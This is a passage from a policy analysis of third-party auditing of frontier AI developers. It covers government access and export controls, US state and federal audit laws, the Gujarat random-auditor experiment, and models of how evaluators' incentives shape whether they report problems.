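The US government used much stronger powers in June. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order was an export control, a legal limit on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the order covered even foreign employees of American companies. Its terms would also have covered AISI's British testers. Anthropic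 suspended access to both models. After two weeks the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), and on 30 June it lifted the order.

In late June Washington also got OpenAI to limit a release by asking it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). President Trump had signed an order that month that ruled out a licensing regime and called for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before wider release. But the process did not yet exist when OpenAI complied, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* casts doubt on whether cooperation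 was really voluntary. In July CNBC reported that the government was deciding which organisations could use the most restricted models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, does not hold these powers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes how it tests models under negotiated agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI gets only the access each company accepts, and it cannot compel a company that declines to sign. In August, officials and companies were finalising a security review for "closed" models, whose developers tightly control them, but TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) found it unclear how the government would enforce the review.

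CAISI and AISI therefore both depend on developers' consent, but a developer risks more by refusing CAISI. If a developer would lose $20 million for each day without foreign customers, an export ban as long as June's would cost it $360 million, far more than giving CAISI's testers access to a model for a few weeks. AISI cannot make a comparable threat, and would need a legal right of access to stop relying on goodwill.

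An export control is also a crude tool for auditing. It can stop a company from supplying a model, but it does not make the company show an evaluator its records or answer questions. In September the White House used its influence to put American review first, which delayed AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. Miles Brundage called the withholding of the model a worrying precedent and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

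### What public money changes

AISI is publicly funded, so Anthropic cannot cut its pay, and it can keep testing other developers' models if one denies it access. Public funding also gives AISI a lot to lose outside its relationship with developers, because ministers and Parliament could punish it for hiding a danger. Because AISI, like METR, has so much else at stake, its conduct cannot test the prediction that unpaid evaluators will be as cautious as paid ones.

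AISI's budget may depend on its access to models. It receives £66 million a year partly because it can examine models that other governments cannot. If ministers would cut that by a third after a leading developer stopped cooperating, AISI would depend on that developer for £22 million a year, even though the developer pays it nothing. Fixing the budget for several years would weaken this dependence.

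Government funding also adds political pressure. AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Ministers may prefer to raise concerns with a developer privately, or to avoid a public dispute that could upset the US government. In the United States, political pressure could make evaluators harsher. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, which effectively blacklisted it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). An American evaluator who clears a company that the administration is fighting may need as much protection as one who criticises a company it favours. There is no public evidence that either government has changed a finding.

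AISI can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its findings. This risk weakens the pressure to be lenient, because an evaluator has less to protect. Suppose the evaluator with four equal clients faces a 40% chance that Washington will end its access to all of them, regardless of what the evaluator publishes. Each client is then worth 0.6 instead of 1. The evaluator loses 0.3 by reporting a problem and 0.09 by hiding it, so it still loses less by hiding, but the outside stake needed to reverse this falls from 3.5 to 2.1. Losing access also means the evaluator learns less and cannot report problems in models it never sees.

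Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects more exclusions because the US government increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that British officials also fear that only the US government will review frontier models. Britain could ask for a time limit on American reviews. If developers shared models 30 days before release and the US government finished its review in 10, AISI would have 20 days left, compared with the week or less it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

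## Laws that require or license AI audits

Governments have begun to require by law the access that developers grant voluntarily. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California has created a scheme for approving auditors, Congress is considering another, and a European code calls for developers to use outside evaluators. Auditors with legal rights should depend less on a developer's goodwill. But all these schemes let the developer choose its auditor, and none of the texts compared here limits when the developer may dismiss one.

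### Who must have an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that build the most computing-intensive models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a framework. From 2028, an auditor must check every year whether the developer meets the act's requirements on frameworks and safety reports. These terms come from the version the state Senate passed. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes the same annual audit in the bill that both houses approved on 29 May.

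In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls for qualified independent evaluators to test models that could cause large-scale harm. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate such models whether or not they sign, but the Code is more specific about using outside evaluators.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still only a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would create two duties:

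- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need an independent verification organisation. This is a private body, licensed by the Commerce Department, that would assess the developer continuously and report at least every six months.

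Connecticut and California approve verifiers but don't require anyone to hire them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes Connecticut's scheme as a multiyear pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but not protect it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study licensing, and legislators there could consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

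| | Must the developer have an audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Right to information | Limits on dismissal | What a bad audit can cost the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Developer | Developer may, but not according to the result | All materials reasonably necessary | None | No penalty in the act |
| EU Code | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Developer | No rule | Adequate access for tests, free of charge after release | None, but no retaliation for tests after release | No penalty in the Code |
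| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yes, yearly | Developer | Developer may, but not according to the result | Materials, records, staff and systems | None | No penalty in the bill |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Yes, for the largest developers | Developer, from those with a licence | No rule yet | Materials, records, staff and systems | None | Its licence, and damages for wilful misconduct |
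| California | No | Developer | Developer may, but not according to the result | None, but the report must list gaps | None | Its state designation or registration |

In Connecticut too, the company would typically choose and pay the verifier, according to AI Frontiers.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813 became Chapter 179 of the state's laws on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, welcomed the governor's signature in a press release. The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, instead states that the bill failed. The essay describes a version that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. A January 2026 draft, which Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, would have set up a state commission. The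 law contains neither the shield nor the commission.

California's SB 813, as enacted, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating verifiers (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed the state's standards is relevant but not decisive.

A companion law regulates the auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, they must join a public register before selling or conducting an audit of compliance with California's AI rules. They may not check their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during an audit. They must also keep their evidence for ten years, which would let an investigator test an old conclusion against new facts. An auditor may not punish an employee who reports the auditor's misconduct to the state. That protection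 matters in a small field, where a junior evaluator may be the only person who knows that a team leader softened a finding.

To join the register, an auditor supplies information about itself and pays a fee, but doesn't have to pass a test. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature, because a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits. Legislators later moved the start from 2027 to 2029, a year after the SB 813 criteria are due. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported the bills as complementary, though they are complementary only if the agency turns those criteria into requirements that an auditor can fail to meet.

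The independence rules could already affect Accenture and METR, Anthropic's two embedded evaluators. SB 813 requires a verifier to have no operational dependence on the company it assesses, and neither evaluator clearly meets that test. The Illinois act bars only a "financial interest in the other party", which may not cover either evaluator's relationship with Anthropic.

### Following a plan or having a good one

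The Illinois audit tests whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. The act lists ten topics a framework must cover, including risk thresholds and the security of unreleased models, but the developer largely decides what to promise on each. A developer that promises two days of outside testing before a launch complies by allowing two days, even if a useful test needs twenty.

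A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether the framework is adequate. The bill requires an AI model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Adequacy is a better question than compliance, but the answer is much softer information, because two honest experts could put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Whether a developer ran a test it had promised is hard information, in the sense used earlier. The theoretical model therefore predicts more leniency from verifiers than from compliance auditors, even though verifiers would have stronger legal powers.

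### Records, redactions and dismissal

Illinois entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, adds access to staff and systems, which is important because, as Chiodo said, auditors mainly need to talk to people. Both texts let a developer impose security measures on the annual auditor, such as restricting note-taking. For licensed verifiers, the federal bill requires such measures to be narrow, and the verifier's report must describe any material limit on its access.

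The laws also differ over who may see what a developer removes from a report. In Illinois, the developer publishes the auditor's report with redactions and explains them in general terms. It must give state officials the redacted version but need not give them the full report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would send its full report to the government and the developer at the same time, and officials could challenge redactions in the public version. Such a rule would have let an official check the redacted evidence behind METR's November study of Anthropic without making it public.

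The largest gap in all these texts concerns the dismissal of auditors. When an American listed company changes its accountant, it must announce the change within four business days, disclose any recent disagreements with the old accountant and ask that accountant for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's statements. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act has a comparable rule for AI auditors. Both require reports that would show who did the work, so readers might notice a change of auditor, but they would not learn the reason for it.

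The EU Code better protects independent evaluators who test a model after its release. Signatories should give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results if they follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure. This lowers *d*, the probability that an evaluator loses a client by reporting a problem. But the protection begins only after the developer has made its most important decision, which is whether to release the model.

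### How a duty changes the bargain

A legal requirement for audits should give scarce auditors leverage over developers, but how much depends on what a developer loses while it has no auditor. In the earlier example, removing a critical evaluator would have been worth $20 million to the developer but would have cost it $60 million in launch delays.

Illinois, by contrast, would require an annual audit and let a developer launch new models before the auditor has finished. A developer that dismisses its auditor in March has months to find another. If it ends the year without an audit, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Both are much less than $20 million. For a developer just above the act's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

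The FRONTIER Act sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so a developer that dismissed its verifier and went six weeks without one could owe $42 million, more than it would gain. But the developer could avoid the penalty by signing with a new verifier on the day it dismissed the old one, even if the new verifier then needed six weeks to learn its systems. The penalty therefore protects a critical verifier only while its competitors cannot take on another client.

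The same daily penalty applies to a developer that denies a verifier timely access. A developer that withheld necessary records for ten days could owe $10 million. This is the federal bill's strongest provision against the quiet delays the model predicts. The developer could still argue that the verifier did not need the records, and the penalty depends on an attorney general suing.

Under the voluntary schemes, a verifier's only leverage is the value of a good certificate. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of losing a $400 million lawsuit, and an audit reduces its expected loss by a fifth. The audit is then worth $4 million a year to the developer. If getting rid of a verifier that criticizes it is worth $20 million, the developer would give up the audit's benefit to do so. It might also find another verifier whose certificate helps just as much in court.

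### A licence as something to lose

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a stake in their assessments that most evaluators now lack, because the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act.

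In the example with four equal clients, each worth 1, the evaluator loses an expected 0.5 by reporting a problem. If it hides the problem and is exposed, it loses its licence and therefore all four clients. At a 10% risk of exposure, the expected loss from hiding is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so reporting is the better choice only if the risk rises above 12.5%. The bill could raise the risk that far, since officials may order a new assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings.

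The calculation assumes the government would revoke the licence. If it did so only half the time, because it had nobody to replace the verifier, and the other clients otherwise reacted as in the starting example, the risk of exposure would have to reach about 18%.

The bill would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Only people who were seriously injured, or representatives of those killed or seriously injured, could sue, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more organisations to apply for licences. However, it covers claims for losses from a catastrophe, and seems to leave a developer free to sue over a critical report that cost it sales. If so, verifiers would face a greater legal risk from their clients than from the public.

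### When no auditor is available

A legal duty to use qualified auditors needs a provision for when there are too few. The EU Code excuses a signatory from the evaluation if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the missing evaluation to the EU's AI Office. Models that are at least as safe as one already assessed are also exempt.

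A developer can itself cause the shortage of evaluators that excuses it. If it offers an evaluator one week of access, a low usage limit and a contract that restricts publication, a careful evaluator may decline. The developer can then truthfully report that it found nobody. The search need not delay a launch, because the developer can run it while the model is still in training. The AI Office could make this harder by asking which evaluators declined and what terms the developer had offered them.

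The FRONTIER Act addresses the scarcity of verifiers by delaying the duty to retain one. The largest developers would have to do so within a year after the government first licenses a verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement". The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for issuing a licence, so the duty might never begin. Dodd-Frank's plan for assigning rating agencies had a similar gap, and the SEC never put it into effect.

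Under the bill, the compliance period would begin for every developer once the government had licensed a verifier with room for a client, even if that verifier could serve only one of them. In that case, a regulator would have to choose between penalising developers that could not find a verifier and quietly waiving the rule. The bill makes some provision for this by requiring a yearly report to Congress on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and their independence.

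METR's study at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the staff these audits might need. It took about 28 person-weeks to examine one question. If an Illinois auditor worked as long on each of the ten framework topics, auditing one developer would take 280 person-weeks, or about six people working for a year. Auditing eight developers would occupy nearly 50 people. METR and Apollo together had between 36 and 70 staff in January. A compliance check may take far less work than METR's research, and accounting firms could do much of it, but the audits would still need many technical specialists relative to the size of the field.

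Illinois also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but in September frontier AI had no accepted standard for a rigorous audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often don't reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. California's criteria for verifiers are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, so they could come too late for the first audits.

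*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve other authors (2026), was published on 10 November 2026 and advised California on implementing its existing transparency law, SB 53. It concluded that the state needed to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. The report built on the approach of an earlier California report on frontier AI policy, which trusts companies to design their own safeguards and lets public bodies verify them. One of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that developers want to hire people who could strengthen the supply of independent auditors, as well as the auditors themselves.

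### The case for private verifiers

Supporters of private verifiers argue that governments are poorly placed to write detailed safety rules for AI, because legislators and agencies understand the systems less well than the companies that build them and because a rule written this year may not fit next year's models. AI Frontiers summarises an alternative that Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, calls "regulatory markets". The government sets the level of safety and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government holds the regulators responsible for the results.

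Dean Ball, a policy analyst and the adviser who moved to OpenAI, has argued for a related idea called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned the idea into model legislation and was the source of SB 813. Fathom (2026) also praised the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification, and in its press release described the aim as a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

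In this view, competition makes verifiers improve their methods. Under the federal bill, for example, an applicant for a licence would propose its own tests and explain how it would update them, and the government could revoke the licence if new technology made those tests obsolete. The lack of accepted standards supports this approach, because a legislature that wrote a fixed test now would probably choose a poor one. A verifier could try a new test on its next assessment without waiting for a change in the law.

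Critics reply that verifiers would compete to please developers. AI Frontiers argues that developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them, giving those bodies a financial reason to be lenient, and proposes mandatory insurance instead. Competition pushes sellers to provide what buyers want, and a developer may want a quick, cheap assessment that finds little.

Supporters can reply that the threat of losing their licence would stop verifiers from being lenient. That depends largely on whether the government can recognise leniency. Disasters are too rare to reveal it in time, so the government would have to repeat assessments or compare verifiers on the same model. Both methods need experts inside the government, and the case for private verifiers rests partly on the belief that governments have too few experts.

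### Choosing the most lenient verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not hide a verifier's finished report from the government. This would block the kind of ratings shopping that issuers of mortgage securities practised. A developer could still interview verifiers before hiring one, ask how they would approach its framework, and learn from other developers which verifiers are strict.

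Scarcity limits this kind of shopping because the most lenient verifier cannot take every client. A hypothetical market has eight developers and five verifiers, the most that Connecticut may approve. The verifiers report 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the serious problems they find, respectively, and developers know these rates.

| Market | Average chance that a verifier reports a serious problem |
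|---|---|
| Developers choose among the five at random | 70% |
| Each verifier can take two clients, and developers fill the most lenient first | 65% |
| Verifiers can take any number of clients, and all developers choose the most lenient | 50% |
| Only the three strictest keep a licence, with two clients each, so two developers go without | 60% |
| Only the three strictest keep a licence, with three clients each | 79% |

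Shopping for a lenient verifier does little harm while every verifier is nearly at capacity. It does much more harm once lenient verifiers can take on more work, which is also when a developer can most easily replace a critical one. The large, competitive market that supporters hope for would therefore weaken auditors' leverage.

A stricter licence is not always better. When the government removes the two most lenient verifiers and the others cannot grow, the average falls from 65% to 60% because two developers have no verifier. The average rises to 79% if each remaining verifier can take a third client. A regulator in this position would do better to help strict verifiers expand before closing the lenient ones.

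Congress may choose a system without licences. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence under the draft, that it would override some state laws, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite parts of it. Without licences, new evaluators could enter the market more quickly, which would ease the shortage, but the government would have no licence to revoke if developers chose an evaluator for its leniency.

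The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from enforcing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk, which could end the Illinois audit before or soon after it begins. If the federal duty then did not take effect until a verifier had capacity, the largest developers would still need a compliance audit, but nobody would have to judge whether their frameworks were good enough.

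## Assigned auditors and pooled fees: the Gujarat experiment and plans for AI

Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act all let the developer choose its auditor. In 2009 the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat worked with four economists to test assigning auditors instead. For two years, 233 industrial plants had to accept an auditor drawn at random and paid from a common pool, and engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares these plants with 240 others that went on hiring their own auditors. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and their plants polluted less.

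### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, whom they chose and paid. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. Most plants in the study were textile factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions.

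The system looked strict on paper. An audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. It could also close a plant that filed no report and cut off its water and electricity.

Yet the plants that chose their own auditors paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. They reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne dust, but engineers who repeated the measurements found 59% above it. Auditors put 73% of the plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, where a reading passes without attracting attention, but the engineers found only 19% in that range.

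These auditors could have many small clients. A team with 15 equal clients would earn less than 7% of its fees from each, below the 10% benchmark that other professions use. This fits the model's prediction that auditors do not become stricter when their income is spread across more clients, if those clients want leniency. However, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so a few plants may have valued honesty.

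### Four changes at once

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, who checked the work and, in the second year, what the auditor earned for accuracy.

| Change | How it worked | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Researchers drew an auditor for each plant | Lowers *d*, because the plant cannot dismiss its auditor |
| Fixed fee from a pool | 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the auditor reported | Takes the fee out of *v* and gives the auditor a well-paid place to lose, which raises *L* |
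| Repeat measurements | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit | Raises *p* |
| Pay for accuracy | 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the rest | Raises *L*, because a false reading can cost the auditor money |

Checking one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than the 20% rate suggests when auditors falsify many readings. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being measured again, there is an 89% chance that engineers will check at least one of them.

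### What the auditors and the plants did

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as within the limit. Assignment and the other changes cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 5%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm reported more violations at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

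Some of the gap between the audit readings and the engineers' repeat measurements may reflect plants cleaning up for the audit rather than dishonest reporting, since plants knew when the auditor would come but not when the engineers would. But advance notice cannot explain why the gap was much smaller at plants with assigned auditors, because those plants also knew the audit date.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The difference came mainly from lower water pollution at the dirtiest plants. Part of it reflects a few very high readings at plants that had kept the old system, and capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

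The way the regulator enforced the limit explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was just above the limit. Truthful audits changed plants' behavior only where the regulator was likely to punish what the audits revealed. An AI developer likewise has little reason to act on an honest report that no regulator, customer or investor will use.

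Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300.

### Which change did the work?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment or repeat measurement would have achieved alone. It also cannot test the model's prediction that protecting auditors and exposing hidden problems work better together. That test would have required some plants with assigned auditors and no repeat measurements, and others with repeat measurements and auditors they chose themselves.

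Assigned auditors' pollution readings fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Readings at the other plants stayed flat. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, although the researchers did not randomize it. The evidence that repeat measurement mattered is weaker. Late in the experiment, engineers also checked some plants that had hired their own auditors, and audit firms that had just experienced such a check then reported more accurately at other plants that had hired their own auditors.

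Extra income alone does not explain the change, since firms that earned the higher fee at assigned plants still reported more leniently elsewhere.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part of the reform would be easy to get around without the others. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked its readings. An auditor whose readings were checked would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose their auditors. An auditor paid less than the cost of measuring would be tempted to skip the measurements, no matter who assigned it.

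The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Drawing lots among a few evaluators

In the experiment's second year, 27 audit firms shared the assigned plants, so managers who resented their plant's auditor were unlikely to be assigned the same one again soon. Frontier AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise, so a fair draw would have to be separate for each kind of risk.

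Suppose four developers need tests for biological risks, two evaluators can do them, and a random draw each year assigns two developers to each evaluator. A developer has a 50% chance of getting the same evaluator the next year and an 87.5% chance of getting it again at least once in the next three years, so the evaluator would still have reason to stay on good terms with the developer's staff. If only one evaluator can test for a given risk, every developer would be assigned to it.

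Assigning evaluators to developers would still help in such a small field, because evaluators could not win more work by being lenient and developers could not dismiss a strict evaluator halfway through an audit.

Annual draws would also waste scarce staff time on learning new systems. The earlier example assumed costs of $200,000 for the first year and $100,000 for each later year. At those rates, a new evaluator every year would cost $200,000 a year, while three-year assignments would average about $133,000 a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has much to learn, but these would give the developer's staff and the evaluator more time to grow close.

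Gujarat's audits were also required by law. Even so, about 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, and assigning auditors made no clear difference to this. An AI developer with no duty to accept an audit could refuse an evaluator it disliked and wait for another to be assigned. With only two candidates, refusing one would amount to choosing the other.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal by two policy researchers, calls for a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, financed by an industry fee. Because the fee would be "opt-in", a developer might leave the scheme after an unfavourable report unless joining committed it for several years. The proposal also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which makes it harder to keep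 politics out of the assignments.

### What a second test can check

Gujarat's engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods as the auditors. Repeating a test is harder with an AI model. Brundage and colleagues report that companies sometimes update a model during a test, or substitute a weaker version without notice when their systems are overloaded. Small differences in settings or timing can also change the result. So if a second evaluator finds a danger that the first did not report, the first may still have been honest.

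Chance adds to the difficulty. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, and two evaluators each let it try 30 times. Each evaluator has about an 18% chance of seeing at most one success, and about the same chance of seeing five or more. One evaluator could therefore honestly call the model nearly harmless while the other calls it worrying. Duflo and colleagues could average out such noise over 1,118 pairs of readings, but an AI evaluator may produce only a handful of reports a year.

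Developers could make repeat tests more informative by keeping a frozen copy of the version tested and its settings, while the evaluator kept its full records. A second team could then regrade the same transcripts, which would reveal results that the evaluator had left out or played down, and rerun the tests on the frozen copy to see whether they get the same results. Neither check would reveal that the evaluator had avoided testing for something awkward, so the second team would also have to choose some of its own tests.

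Checks would also need to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If the fund or regulator repeats the tests behind one report in five, an evaluator that hides one problem in one report faces a 28% risk of exposure instead of 10% in the example with four equal clients, assuming the second test always finds the problem. The evaluator then loses 0.42 by hiding the problem, still less than the 0.5 it loses by reporting it. Repeat tests would work if evaluators also had some protection against losing access.

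Disagreement between evaluators can be useful even when nobody can say who is right. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to embed several evaluation organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. An evaluator would find it riskier to soften a judgement if it knew that someone from another organisation had seen the same evidence.

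The hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy would be paying auditors for accuracy. If a fund paid evaluators more when a second test agreed with their results, evaluators could earn the bonus by running the same standard tests as everyone else and leaving out unusual findings. The letter also opposes any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings, presumably to stop developers from buying favorable ones. A bonus for accuracy might break that rule as written.

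Planting a known problem would be a better way to check evaluators' work. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether its monitor reports the change. A regulator could have engineers hide a known flaw in a test version of a model, or a false entry in a set of records. This would show whether evaluators can find problems and whether they report them. But the developer would probably have to help, and it could warn an evaluator it wanted to succeed.

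### What a small levy would buy

Gujarat's pool used money that the researchers had raised, but an AI pool would need a lasting source. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion a year would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a large listed American company pays for its financial audit.

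The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set minimum requirements for evaluators, and rotate them after a fixed period. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

Four developers that each spent $50 billion would contribute $100 million a year in total. At about $460,000 per person, the rough labour cost used earlier, that would pay for about 217 people if the fund spent nothing on computing. If the fund also bought computing for 100 investigations like METR's at OpenAI, at $400,000 each, it would have $60 million left for pay, enough for about 130 people.

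Because the field has only a few hundred specialists, money would no longer be the main constraint. A fund that grew faster than the supply of evaluators would mostly raise their salaries. It could spend part of its early income on training new evaluators.

A levy on capital spending would raise little from a developer that rents its computers, unless the levy also counted rent. Revenue would fall whenever companies cut their investment, which might be when they were also cutting their safety teams.

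Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They mention insurers and three other sources of money. The table adds who might allocate the money and where pressure could remain.

| Source of money | Who could allocate it | Where pressure could remain |
|---|---|---|
| A levy on the industry | An industry body or an independent organisation | A few developers supply most of the money |
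| A pool run by a regulator | The regulator | Ministers or legislators can reward and punish evaluators |
| Businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work | The businesses, or a body acting for them | Each business can wait for others to pay |

A levy works best if the law makes it compulsory. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government money to paying its evaluator directly, but any contributor could still leave a voluntary pool.

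### When one fund pays every evaluator

A pooled fund can do more for independence than simply ending fees from developers, which did not change the evaluator's choice in the model. With a pool, evaluators still earn fees, but the fund, rather than the developer, can withdraw them if it learns that an evaluator has hidden something.

Suppose again that an evaluator has four clients, each worth 1, with half of that value from fees and half from access. Developers can still restrict access after a bad report, but the fund pays all the fees, worth 2 in total.

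| Arrangement | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers pay | 0.50 | 0.15 | No |
| Fund pays and always drops an evaluator caught hiding a problem | 0.25 | 0.275 | Yes |
| Fund pays but drops it only half the time | 0.25 | 0.175 | No |
| Fund drops it half the time, and repeat tests double the risk of exposure | 0.25 | 0.35 | Yes |

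The fund has to be willing to stop paying a dishonest evaluator, which will be difficult if it has no replacement. Repeat tests can partly make up for the fund's reluctance to drop an evaluator.

The same power makes a fund dangerous if developers influence it. An evaluator that depended on four developers for fees could survive losing one, but a single fund can take away all of its fees. In the second row of the table, the evaluator is no longer better off reporting if a damaging report brings even a 2% chance that the fund will drop it, because this adds 0.04 to the cost of reporting. If the fund always drops dishonest evaluators and repeat tests also double the risk of exposure, the evaluator is still better off reporting as long as the chance of being dropped for a damaging report is below 15%.

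Developers could influence the fund without seats on its board. If each contributed in proportion to its spending, one company might supply half of a $100 million pool. If that company left, the fund would lose $50 million, enough to pay 109 people. Administrators could foresee this and quietly prefer evaluators that the company tolerates. Collecting contributions several years in advance would weaken the threat, as would a reserve. A reserve of $100 million would let the fund maintain its spending for two years after the company left.

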